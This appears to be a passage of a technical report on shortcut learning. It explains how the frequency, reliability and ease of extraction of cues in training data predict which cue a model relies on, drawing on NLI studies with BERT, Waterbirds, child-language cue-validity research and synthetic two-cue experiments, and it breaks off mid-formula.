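# Predicting which cues a model will rely on by varying their frequency in training data

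## Cues, labels and what it means for a model to rely on one

A model that learns from labelled examples must pick up a property of the inputs that correlates with the right answer, and often several properties do. The model may use any of them, and its answers on data like the training data can look much the same whichever it uses. To predict which property a model will use, researchers change how often each one appears in the training data and how often it points to the right answer. They then train a model and test it on inputs where the properties point to different answers.

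A well-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. MNLI, a standard training set for the task, has 392,702 sentence pairs, each labeled as entailment (the second sentence follows), contradiction or neutral. In a few of these pairs, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs where the second sentence follows and 261 where it does not, so predicting entailment from the shared words is right about 90% of the time. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it on all of MNLI (fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset). BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. It scored 16% on new pairs that share words but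 where the second sentence does not follow, and 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, give the example of the model treating "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer".

BERT probably had the information it needed. Lovering and colleagues point to earlier work in which a classifier recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like their test pairs to the training set, BERT's accuracy on the test pairs rose to about 100%. Some of that gain may come from memorizing sentence templates. In further runs, they withheld some templates from the added pairs, and BERT got every withheld subject-object swap right but still got every withheld passive wrong. Even so, the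 training data clearly had a large effect on the outcome, and McCoy and colleagues left open the question of "how many contradicting examples are required?"

### The terms

A *cue*, which papers usually call a "feature", is any property of the input that a model could use to choose its output. The *target cue* is the one the designers want the model to use, here the meaning of the two sentences. In some experiments it predicts the label perfectly, and in others only most of the time. A *spurious cue*, or *shortcut*, such as word overlap, goes with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere.

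The *frequency* of a cue is the share of training examples that contain it. Its *reliability* is the share of those examples whose label is the one the cue indicates; some papers call this "predictivity". The two can differ greatly. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the overlap pairs again in a slightly smaller version of MNLI and found 2,380 among 391,722 examples; 2,139 of those 2,380 are labeled entailment. Overlap is therefore about 90% reliable but present in only 0.6% of the examples.

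A cue's reliability is the share of examples with the cue that have a given label, which is easy to confuse with the share of examples with that label that have the cue. Waterbirds is an image set made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water, so a water background is 85% reliable as a sign of a waterbird. This figure is below 95% because the training images contain many more landbirds than waterbirds.

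*Ease of extraction* is how little data or computation a given model needs to detect a cue. Checking whether two sentences share their words is presumably easier than working out who followed whom. Unlike frequency and reliability, ease of extraction depends on the model as well as the data, and a later section treats it formally. Papers call it "extractability" or "availability", but in the psychology of learning, a cue's availability is how often it is present, which is frequency in the sense used here. In machine learning, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses "availability" for how easily a model can extract a feature from the input.

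*Reliance* is how far a trained model's outputs follow a cue when cues conflict. A strong association between a cue and a label in the training data does not guarantee reliance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied ten surface cues associated with particular labels in MNLI. They edited each cue out of sentence pairs without changing the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the model's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that combination multiplies the odds of the associated label by ten. An edit can disturb more than the cue it removes, so these drops are upper limits on each cue's effect.

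### Four kinds of example

One target cue and one spurious cue can each be present or absent, so every example falls into one of four cells. Lovering and colleagues based their experiments on these cells. The table shows them for MNLI, using Zhang and Pavlick's counts, and for the Waterbirds training images.

| Cell | Word overlap in MNLI | Background in Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | overlap, follows: 2,139 | waterbird on water: 1,057 |
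| Neither cue | no overlap, does not follow: 260,940 | landbird on land: 3,498 |
| Spurious only | overlap, does not follow: 241 | landbird on water: 184 |
| Target only | no overlap, follows: 128,402 | waterbird on land: 56 |

The cues disagree in the spurious-only and target-only cells. Examples from these cells are *distinguishing examples*, because the label shows which cue to follow. A target-only example is evidence that the label can hold without the spurious cue, while a spurious-only example is evidence that the spurious cue is not enough for the label. MNLI has more than 128,000 target-only pairs, but BERT still failed. A model can fit all of them by answering "entailment" wherever words overlap and using other cues everywhere else. Only the spurious-only pairs are evidence against that mixed rule. McCoy and colleagues found 261 of them, but the count overstates the evidence, because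 133 have a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, and a model could account for those with a separate rule about "not".

To test for reliance, the experimenter chooses how many examples to draw from each cell of the partition, trains the model on that mix, and measures its error separately on new examples from each cell. A model that relies on the spurious cue will make many errors on spurious-only examples and few where the cues agree. Comparing the cells matters because a model that merely finds the task hard will fail in all of them. McCoy and colleagues ran the same check on people. Crowd workers found the new pairs harder than ordinary ones, but their errors did not line up with the cue. They were right on 75% of the pairs where the second sentence follows and 77% of those where it does not. BERT's errors did, since it was right on 95% of the word-overlap pairs where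 the second sentence follows and only 16% of those where it does not.

### What adding distinguishing examples changes

A common design starts from a training set split evenly between "both" and "neither". The spurious cue is then present in half of the examples and always right, and nothing in the data separates it from the target cue. The experimenter replaces a share *p* of the set, taken equally from the two halves, with spurious-only examples. "Both" and "neither" now each make up (1 − *p*)/2 of the set, and the spurious cue is present in the "both" examples and in the new ones:

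frequency = (1 − *p*)/2 + *p* = (1 + *p*)/2

The cue is right only in the "both" examples, so

reliability = [(1 − *p*)/2] / [(1 + *p*)/2] = (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

Lovering and colleagues used the values of *p* in this table, along with zero, when they fine-tuned language models to judge grammar.

| Share replaced (*p*) | Frequency of spurious cue | Reliability of spurious cue | Training examples that the spurious cue alone gets right |
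|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 55% | 81.8% | 90% |
| 20% | 60% | 66.7% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 33.3% | 50% |

In this design, each level of reliability comes with exactly one frequency, because eliminating *p* from the two formulas gives frequency = 1/(1 + reliability). If a model relies less on the spurious cue at *p* = 10% than at 1%, the cue's lower reliability is the natural explanation, but the design cannot by itself separate that effect from the effect of higher frequency. The design also doesn't cover the opening case, since a cue that is 90% reliable has a frequency of about 53% here, compared with 0.6% for word overlap in MNLI.

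Other mixes can change the spurious cue's frequency without changing its reliability. In a set of 1,000 examples with 450 "both", 50 "spurious only" and 500 "neither", the spurious cue has a frequency of 50% and a reliability of 90%. Changing the counts to 90, 10 and 900 lowers its frequency to 10% and keeps its reliability at 90%, but also cuts the number of examples with the target cue from 450 to 90. Replacing 360 of the "neither" examples with target-only ones brings that number back to 450, but raises the number of distinguishing examples (those with only one of the two cues) from 10 to 370, compared with 50 in the first mix. As long as the target cue is perfectly reliable and the set stays the same size, changing the spurious cue's frequency always changes something else, and the experimenter can only choose which other property changes.

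Two interventions on word overlap give a rough hint about whether a cue's frequency or its reliability matters more. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 training pairs that all share words, and in half of them the second sentence does not follow from the first. By their counts, this raised the frequency of overlap from 0.6% to nearly 8% and cut its reliability from 89% to about 53%. BERT stopped relying on overlap, at least for the templates in training. Zhang and Pavlick further trained Llama 2 7B, a later and larger language model, on artificial pairs in which overlap was present in every entailment pair and in no other, giving it a frequency of one third and a reliability of 100%. Accuracy on spurious-only pairs fell towards zero. Frequency rose steeply in both studies, but reliance and reliability both fell in the first and rose in the second. The models and training procedures differ,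 so this comparison is suggestive at best, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more frequent cue always gains influence.

### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a spurious cue that works in training and fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures that follow this pattern, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear in other positions, because it learned location and ignored shape. The shortcut depended on the network's architecture as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies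 the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken it.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions, and therefore cues that are easy to extract. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call it well documented, but testing it requires a definition of "simple". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. A network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy, but networks trained on the stacked images used the digit alone. Randomising the vehicles left their outputs essentially unchanged,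 while randomising the digits destroyed their accuracy. In an experiment on artificial data, networks relied on the simple cue even when it was only 95% reliable and the complex cues were perfectly reliable. Simplicity bias could therefore cause shortcut learning if spurious cues tend to be simple, as Shah and colleagues hypothesise.

### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the cue

Developers usually test a model on examples held out from the same source as the training data, so the test set has the same mix of cells as the training set. If it contains no distinguishing examples, every rule that fits the training data scores equally well on it. At least three rules fit the stars and moons, since a network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang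 and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic to create training data that two rules fit equally well. In each of the 200 training examples, the answer is both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. Given 17 and 5, the first rule yields 19 and the second yields 3. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first number in about 65% of such conflicts and the second in about 35%. Test examples like those in the training set could not have revealed this split.

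A test with only a few distinguishing examples reveals little about which cue a model relies on. The 261 spurious-only pairs in MNLI are 0.07% of the set, so a model that gets every such pair wrong loses about seven items in a test of 10,000. Scores vary by more than that between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on the ordinary development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, while accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A higher score on the ordinary test does not rule out reliance on overlap either. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI, and both scored 92% to 93% on the ordinary test. On pairs where overlap misleads, they scored 39% and 45%, which is well above the 16% BERT scored on its overlap pairs but still below the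 50% that guessing would give.

The 100 BERT runs used the same training examples, with the same cue frequencies and reliabilities, but relied on overlap to very different degrees. A prediction from training data can therefore at best give the average reliance and its spread over many runs. If researchers train only one model on each mix, they may mistake variation between runs for an effect of the mix.

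## Sentence cues in child language learners, and the difference between common and reliable

In the early 1980s, psychologists were already using a cue's frequency and reliability to predict how far a learner would rely on it. Their learners were people. The Competition Model, which Elizabeth Bates and Brian MacWhinney developed, is a theory of how listeners work out who did what to whom. In "the dog is chasing the cats", the dog comes before the verb and the singular "is" agrees with it, so word order and agreement both favour the dog as the actor. Animacy (whether a noun names a living thing) doesn't help here, because both nouns are animate. In the model, each cue has a strength, the strengths of cues that favour the same noun add up, and the listener picks the noun with the larger total. A cue's strength depends mainly on its *validity*, which Matessa and Anderson (2000), in *Modelling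 focused learning in role assignment*, define as

cue validity = availability × reliability

Availability is the psychologists' term for frequency, and a cue is right when it points to the right noun.

Researchers can estimate a cue's availability and reliability by counting in texts. MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl (1984), in *Cue validity and sentence interpretation in English, German, and Italian*, give examples from German, where some articles and pronouns mark the subject. The pronoun *er* ("he") is 100% reliable, but the article *der* is about 65% reliable because it has several other uses. They put the availability of *der* as a subject cue at about 0.25, so its validity would be about 0.16 (0.25 × 0.65).

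### Setting sentence cues against each other

To measure reliance, MacWhinney and colleagues read 81 short sentences to each of 68 adults: 24 English speakers, 24 Italian speakers and 20 German speakers. Each sentence had two nouns and a verb, and the listener named the actor. The verb came first, second or last, and agreed with the first noun, the second or both. One or both nouns were animate, and stress fell on one noun or neither. The 81 sentences covered every combination, so many were odd. Given a sentence like "the pencil are kicking the cows", English speakers followed word order and chose the pencil, while Italians followed agreement and chose the cows.

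The table shows how much of the variation in listeners' choices each cue accounted for on its own.

| Cue | English | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 50.0% | 1.4% | not significant |
| Agreement | 0.9% | 54.0% | 10.4% |
| Animacy | 1.0% | 4.2% | 20.2% |

The pattern fits what is known about the three languages. English speakers nearly always put the actor before the verb, and English verb endings carry little information. Italians use all six orders of subject, verb and object in conversation and leave out up to 70% of subjects, so the verb ending is often the best evidence of who the actor is. Germans normally rely on case marking, which completely determined their answers in pilot tests. The experimenters therefore chose German nouns whose case was ambiguous, so the German column shows which cues people use when their best one is missing.

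Listeners can use a cue even when it explains only a small share of the variance. Germans chose the first noun about 62% of the time in all three word orders. This preference for the first noun does not show up in the table because it was the same in every order. Italians also used word order when agreement was ambiguous. With the verb in the middle, they chose the first noun 73% of the time in these sentences, compared with 93% for English speakers.

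These results support the general idea that people rely on valid cues, but they are a weak test of the formula. MacWhinney and colleagues ranked the cues mostly by reasoning about each grammar and did not calculate each cue's validity. MacWhinney had tested the formula more directly in an earlier study, which they describe, by estimating the availability and reliability of 13 Hungarian sound rules from word lists and a dictionary. The resulting validities had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the order in which children learn the rules.

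### Why children and adults rank the cues differently

*A Theory of Language Learning* (Worden, 2021; written in 1996) summarises evidence that children and adults often rank the cues in different orders. This suggests that a cue's validity in the language is not the only influence on its rank. Italian children under seven rely most on animacy and then on word order, while Italian adults rely most on agreement. French children under six put subject-verb-object order first, but French adults rank it below animacy and two kinds of agreement. English speakers of all ages put word order first in this summary. However, *A cross-linguistic study of the development of sentence interpretation strategies* (Bates, MacWhinney and colleagues, 1984) cites earlier studies in which English-speaking children started with meaning and context and moved to word order later.

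The Competition Model explains such shifts with *conflict validity*, which is also availability times reliability, but calculated only from sentences in which the cue disagrees with another cue. According to Matessa and Anderson, overall validity predicts which cues children acquire first, and conflict validity usually predicts which ones adults rely on. In Dutch, for example, word order has higher overall validity than case marking but lower conflict validity.

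The proposed mechanism is learning from errors. When the learner picks the wrong noun, the cues that favoured the right one gain strength, and after a correct answer nothing changes. A beginner makes mistakes on all kinds of sentences, so each cue's strength at first grows in line with its overall validity. Once word order is strong enough, a Dutch learner gets the ordinary sentences right and stops learning from them. The learner still makes errors on sentences such as *De man zag zij* (word for word "the man saw she", meaning "she saw the man"), where word order favours "the man" and case favours "she". From then on only case marking gains strength, and it eventually overtakes word order.

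McDonald and MacWhinney tested this account in 1991 with shapes in place of sentences. Matessa and Anderson describe the experiment. Participants saw two figures at a time and learned by trial and error which one was "dominant". Size, shading and shape were the cues, and the experimenters fixed their statistics in advance. (They rotated the roles of the three cues among participants; the table shows one assignment.)

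| | Size | Shading | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, all trials | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Reliability, all trials | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| Overall validity | 80% | 55% | 48% |
| Availability, conflict trials | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Reliability, conflict trials | 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Conflict validity | 20% | 80% | 52% |

The cues conflicted in 25 of every 100 trials. Size was right in all of the other 75 but in only 5 of the 25 conflicts. Over 200 trials, participants relied most on size early on and most on shading later, as the Competition Model predicts.

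The model was less accurate in predicting which cue would rank second. Conflict validity puts shape well ahead of size, but participants still used size more than shape at the end, both in this experiment and in a second one with different figures. Matessa and Anderson suggest that people try one cue at a time and learn only whether that cue worked, so someone who keeps choosing by size or shading gets little evidence about shape. A simulation built on this idea reproduced the final order of the cues. Its correlation with participants' behaviour was lower than the Competition Model's in the first experiment (0.70 against 0.81) and higher in the second (0.90 against 0.63). If they are right, a cue that learners favour early can keep some of its advantage even after they have seen plenty of evidence against it.

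The evidence from children also fits the theory only partly. Sokolov (1988), in *Cue validity in Hebrew sentence comprehension*, tested Hebrew speakers aged four, five, seven and nine, as well as adults, on six competing cues. Validities estimated from texts correlated strongly with cue strengths, except among the youngest. Matessa and Anderson cite this study as evidence that overall validity predicts what children learn first, but the correlation failed for the youngest children. Sokolov suggests that the older participants had become more sensitive to reliability.

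### Frequency sets the speed, reliability sets the end point

In Worden's rival reading, a cue's final strength depends only on its reliability, while its frequency determines how quickly the learner reaches that strength. Suppose cue 1 points to one noun and cues 2 and 3 point to the other. Worden's learner computes a product for each noun from the cues' reliabilities, without using their frequencies, and picks the noun with the larger product. The products are *r*₁(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃) for the first noun and (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂*r*₃ for the second, where each *r* is a cue's reliability.

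Worden also suggests that a cue's reliability may change for a child. French children who don't yet understand object pronouns may learn mainly from sentences without them, where word order is more reliable than in French as a whole. Counts from adult texts would then give the wrong reliability for a child. Worden leaves open whether this account fits the data better than cue validity does.

A small logistic model shows how both readings can be right at different stages of training. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, equally often; +1 could mean that the first noun is the actor. A cue *x* is +1 or −1 when it points to one of the answers and 0 when it is absent. It is present with probability *f* and, when present, matches the label with probability *r*. The model multiplies each cue by a weight *w*, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and gives the answer +1 a probability of

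σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

All weights start at zero. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer).

At the start, the model gives both answers a probability of one half, and each example pushes a cue's weight by ½*yx*. The product *yx* is +1 when the cue is present and right, which has probability *fr*. It is −1 when the cue is present and wrong, which has probability *f*(1 − *r*), and it is 0 otherwise. The average first step is therefore proportional to

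*fr* − *f*(1 − *r*) = *f*(2*r* − 1)

The final weight follows from Bayes' rule. When a cue points to +1, the odds in favour of +1 are *r* to 1 − *r*. Frequency cancels out, because the cue is present equally often under both labels. If the cues are independent once the label is known, their odds multiply and the logarithms of the odds add up. The logistic model also adds up its weighted cues, so it makes the best possible predictions when each weight is

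*w* = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))

Taking logarithms of Worden's two products leads to the same comparison.

Consider cue A, which is common but only fairly reliable, and cue B, which is rare but almost always right.

| | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency *f* | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reliability *r* | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Overall validity *fr* | 0.60 | 0.099 |
| First step, *f*(2*r* − 1) | 0.40 | 0.098 |
| Final weight, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) | 1.10 | 4.60 |

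Cue A's weight starts out growing about four times faster, but it ends at less than a quarter of cue B's. If the two cues disagree early in training, the model follows A. At the end it follows B, with a probability of σ(4.60 − 1.10), or about 97%. This is also how often B is right when the two cues disagree:

(0.99 × 0.25)/(0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75) ≈ 0.97

In this example, the model's early ranking of the cues matches their overall validity, and its final ranking matches their conflict validity. The change comes from further training on the same data.

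For a cue that appears on its own, the average push at weight *w* is *f*(*r* − σ(*w*)). Frequency multiplies the whole expression, so a cue that is half as common takes twice as long to reach any given weight but ends at the same final weight. The push also shrinks as the model's predictions improve, so this is a gradual version of learning from errors.

The first-step formula is close but not identical to the Competition Model's product. In the Competition Model, a cue that is always present and right half the time has a validity of 0.5, about five times that of cue B. But if there are only two possible answers, that cue carries no information, and its first step and final weight in the logistic model are both zero. MacWhinney and colleagues mention a simulation of learning word forms that deals with this problem differently, adding 0.1 to a cue's strength when it is right and subtracting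 0.2 when it is wrong. The average change is then *f*(0.3*r* − 0.2), so a cue has to be right more than two thirds of the time to gain strength, however common it is.

The derivation depends on three assumptions, and real learners can break all of them:

- **The cues are independent once the label is known.** Size in the figures experiment was not. It was always right in the absence of conflict and right only 20% of the time in conflicts, so its 80% reliability is a poor guide to what it adds to the other cues. And if two cues always appear together and agree, the model will divide the weight between them.
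- **The cues are equally easy to extract.** The logistic model receives each cue as a ready-made number. A child has to work out agreement by comparing the verb with both nouns, which may be one reason why Italian children come to it late. The next section looks at networks for which one cue is easier to extract than the other.
- **Training runs to convergence on enough data.** Cue B is present and wrong in only one example in a thousand. A small training set may contain no such example, in which case B's weight has no finite end point. Training may also stop while A is still ahead. A later section covers how the preferred cue can depend on the size of the dataset.

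### Frequency in image classifiers and in BERT

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) present evidence in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* that neural networks tend to pick up common features. They trained 20 networks of the same design (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network saw a random 45,000 of the training images, and average test accuracy was 84.5%. From the last layer of each network, they took the 50 directions along which its internal activations varied most. They treated these directions as features and grouped those that were strongly correlated across networks, which left 680 distinct features. The more images contained a feature, the more networks learned it. The relationship was at least linear, and the results were similar for networks trained on 10,000 images and for photographs of house numbers.

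All the networks had the same architecture and dataset, and only the random seed and the sample of images differed. Jiang and colleagues did not change any feature's frequency, however, so the correlation may have other causes. Common features may also be more reliable or easier to extract, and the study measured neither property. The counting method could also inflate the correlation. A feature counts as present in an image if it is active enough in any network that has learned it, so a feature that many networks share has more chances to be counted. Hermann and colleagues, whose experiments come in the next section, instead set the reliability and ease of extraction of their cues by hand.

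Jiang and colleagues propose a simple theory in which a network has room for a limited number of features and draws them with probability proportional to their frequency. Frequency matters more in this theory than in the logistic model, where a rare cue reaches its full weight if training lasts long enough. In their theory, a network may never learn a rare cue because more common features have taken up the space.

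In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch on the English Wikipedia many times, controlling how often 60 chosen verbs appeared in the training text. They then hid the verb in each test sentence and checked whether BERT ranked the right form, such as "add" or "adds", above the wrong one. Many test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, with only the subject showing whether the verb should be singular or plural.

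BERT had clearly learned something general about agreement. Before any manipulation, its error rate on the nonsense sentences was 15.6% when the subject and verb had appeared together in training and 17.6% when they never had. But the error rate also varied with the natural frequencies of the two forms. It was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other, and 62.5% when the other form was at least 16 times as common.

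Common forms also tend to be common relative to their alternatives, so Wei and colleagues tested the two effects separately. In one set of runs, the singular and plural forms of each verb appeared equally often in BERT's training data, from 1 to 10,000 times each. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. The total amount of training text changed by less than 1% across these runs, so it probably does not explain the drop. In the other set, they fixed the count of one form at 100 or 1,000 and varied the count of the other. Errors on the fixed form rose as the other form became more common.

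Wei and colleagues use "relative frequency" for something closer to what this report has so far called reliability. A model that always picks the same form will be right half the time in training if the two forms are equally common, and about 99% of the time if the form it picks is 100 times as common as the other. The first set of runs therefore varied how often BERT saw a verb while keeping this shortcut useless, and the second set varied how reliable the shortcut was.

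The two effects also seem to arise in different ways. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical number from BERT's internal representations. For rare verbs, the probe often failed to tell whether a form was singular or plural, and BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn the number of its forms. The probe's errors in reading the number of the subject or the verb accounted for most of BERT's errors in the first set of runs. In the second set, BERT made more errors as the competing form became more common, but the probe did equally well. In these cases, BERT seemed to represent grammatical number correctly but still predict the more common form.

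This second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most reliable cue eventually wins. The subject's number predicts the verb form almost perfectly, so a fully trained logistic model with access to both cues would follow it at any frequency ratio. Perhaps BERT had not trained long enough on the rarer forms, or perhaps a strong preference for a common word persists in this kind of network. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether BERT represents the agreement rule in these cases but overrides it, or does not represent it.

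## Two artificial cues, one easier to extract

In the last section's logistic model, the cues were equally easy to extract. To study what happens when they are not, Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with two cues, whose reliability and ease of extraction they could set separately. Both cues are present in every example, so frequency cannot explain any of the differences in the results.

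### Earlier signs that ease matters

In an earlier paper, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) studied a network trained on data in which one cue appears in every example and a second cue appears in only some. The common cue slowed the learning of the rarer one, an effect they named *gradient starvation*. In the logistic model, this happens because the gradient from each example shrinks as the model's predictions improve. Once the common cue has raised the probability of the right answer from 50% to 99%, the gradient is scaled by 0.01 instead of 0.5, so the weight on a rarer cue in the same example gets a fiftieth of the update it would have had at the start.

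Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, replaced frequency with a more general "strength" and gave a formal definition. If *s*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *z*ⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature *j*, then *i* starves *j* when

d*z*ⱼ* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

In words, making *i* stronger makes the network respond less to *j*. They proved that this happens in very wide networks when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. They also showed it with two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the clouds slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and other optimisers did not change this. Hermann and colleagues point out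 that "strength" in this theory mixes a cue's reliability with its ease of extraction.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested ease of extraction more directly. A linear classifier could read colour most easily from the upper layers of untrained image networks, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. The networks came to represent colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, the same order as before training. In another experiment, a single linear layer could extract one cue, while the other required a nonlinear computation (exclusive or). The harder cue's reliability was fixed at 90%, and the easier cue sometimes suppressed it despite being less reliable.

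Hermann and Lampinen measured what a classifier could read from a network's internal representations, but a network can represent a cue without relying on it, as BERT may have done with rare verb forms. Shah and colleagues measured reliance directly in the experiments with digits and vehicles. They also proved that networks with one hidden layer favour the simpler cue on a stylised dataset, and found that using an ensemble of networks did not reliably remove the bias.

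### Building the two cues

In the datasets of Hermann and colleagues, each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. One number, *z*ₛ, is the spurious cue, and the other, *z*꜀, is the target cue. Given the label, the two numbers follow a Gaussian distribution with means *y*μₛ and *y*μ꜀, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. A positive number points to +1 and a negative number to −1. A cue's reliability is therefore the probability that its number has the same sign as the label:

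reliability = Φ(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A mean of 1.28 gives a reliability of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%.

The network never sees the two hidden numbers. It receives a list of 100 numbers, which in the basic design is

*x* = *a*ₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + *a*꜀*z*꜀*w*꜀

Here *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random vectors of length 1, and *a*ₛ and *a*꜀ are the *amplifications* of the two cues. A cue with a larger amplification accounts for more of the variation in the input. Only the ratio *a*ₛ/*a*꜀ matters in these experiments.

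*Nesting* is the other way to control how easy a cue is to extract. Before adding the two parts together, the experimenters pass a cue through one or more layers of a random network. The cue is still in the input, but the trained network has to undo those layers to extract it.

The main experiments use amplification without nesting. The target cue is 90% reliable, and the spurious cue is at most that reliable but is amplified at least as strongly. Each training set has 3,200 examples, split equally between the labels. The standard network has eight layers of 128 units and is trained for 100 passes through the data. Reported results are averages over ten runs.

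### Why the measure subtracts an optimal classifier

After training, Hermann and colleagues test the network on 900 points that form a regular grid over the two hidden numbers. The cues disagree on half of this grid. If *ŷ* is the network's answer (+1 or −1), its reliance on the spurious cue is

reliance = |average of *ŷ* × sign(*z*ₛ)| − |average of *ŷ* × sign(*z*꜀)|

A network that uses only the spurious cue scores +1, and one that uses only the target cue scores −1.

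This score alone cannot show whether the network overuses the spurious cue. Both cues are noisy, so even an ideal statistician would use both of them. For these Gaussian data, the best classifier adds up the two hidden numbers with weights proportional to μₛ − 0.6μ꜀ for the spurious cue and μ꜀ − 0.6μₛ for the target cue. With reliabilities of 85% and 90%, the weights are 0.27 and 0.66, which works out to a reliance of about −0.67 on the grid. With two equally reliable cues, the weights are equal and the reliance is zero. A network with a reliance of zero would therefore be using the cues as well as possible in the second case, but far overusing the spurious cue in the first. Hermann and colleagues define

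shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A model with zero bias weighs the cues as the training statistics warrant. It may still use the spurious cue, so a designer who expects that cue to stop being predictive after training may want a negative bias.

### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

When both cues were 90% reliable, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they also relied more on a spurious cue that was less reliable than the target. They clearly did so, for example, when the spurious cue was 85% reliable and the amplification ratio was 64. The overall pattern was similar when the correlation between the cues was 0.4 or 0.8.

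The bias also depended on the network. With the data fixed at 85% and a ratio of 64, deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in the function applied at each hidden unit. Those with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) were more biased than those with linear units. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear networks showed little. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both cues were amplified equally, the networks favoured the one nested under fewer layers.

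A ratio of 64 is extreme, because it gives the spurious cue about 4,000 times the variance of the target cue. The experiment shows that a model can rely on a cue that is easier to extract over one that is more reliable, but it doesn't show how often cues in real data differ enough for this to happen.

### From hidden numbers to photographs

Hermann and colleagues used the same two hidden numbers to colour a circle and a square in each image. The spurious cue set the circle's colour and the target cue set the square's. They made the circle's colour easier to extract by enlarging the circle, from the same area as the square to five times as large. As the circle grew, ResNet18, a standard image network, became more biased towards it. At four times the square's area, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was the less reliable cue. This ratio is much smaller than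 64, although area and amplification are not directly comparable.

The next test used photographs from Waterbirds. The bird was 99% reliable as a cue to the label, and the experimenters varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more reliable, accuracy increased on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply on images where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The result was similar when networks had to predict whether a celebrity's face was labeled "attractive" in photographs where smiling was the other cue.

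Hermann and colleagues conclude from this excess reliance that the background is easier to extract than the bird. That reasoning alone is circular, because ease of extraction is supposed to explain the reliance. Their next experiment provides independent evidence. They enlarged the birds, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it, and trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. The networks then relied more on the bird, even when the background was as reliable as before. The pattern also appeared when they trained only the last layer of a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

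### Which cue leads after the first step

A simple formula combines reliability and ease at the start of training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, consider a target cue that always points to the label *y* and a spurious cue that points to *u*. The two agree in a share α of the training examples. Each cue has a strength β, and the spurious cue dominates early training when

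βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

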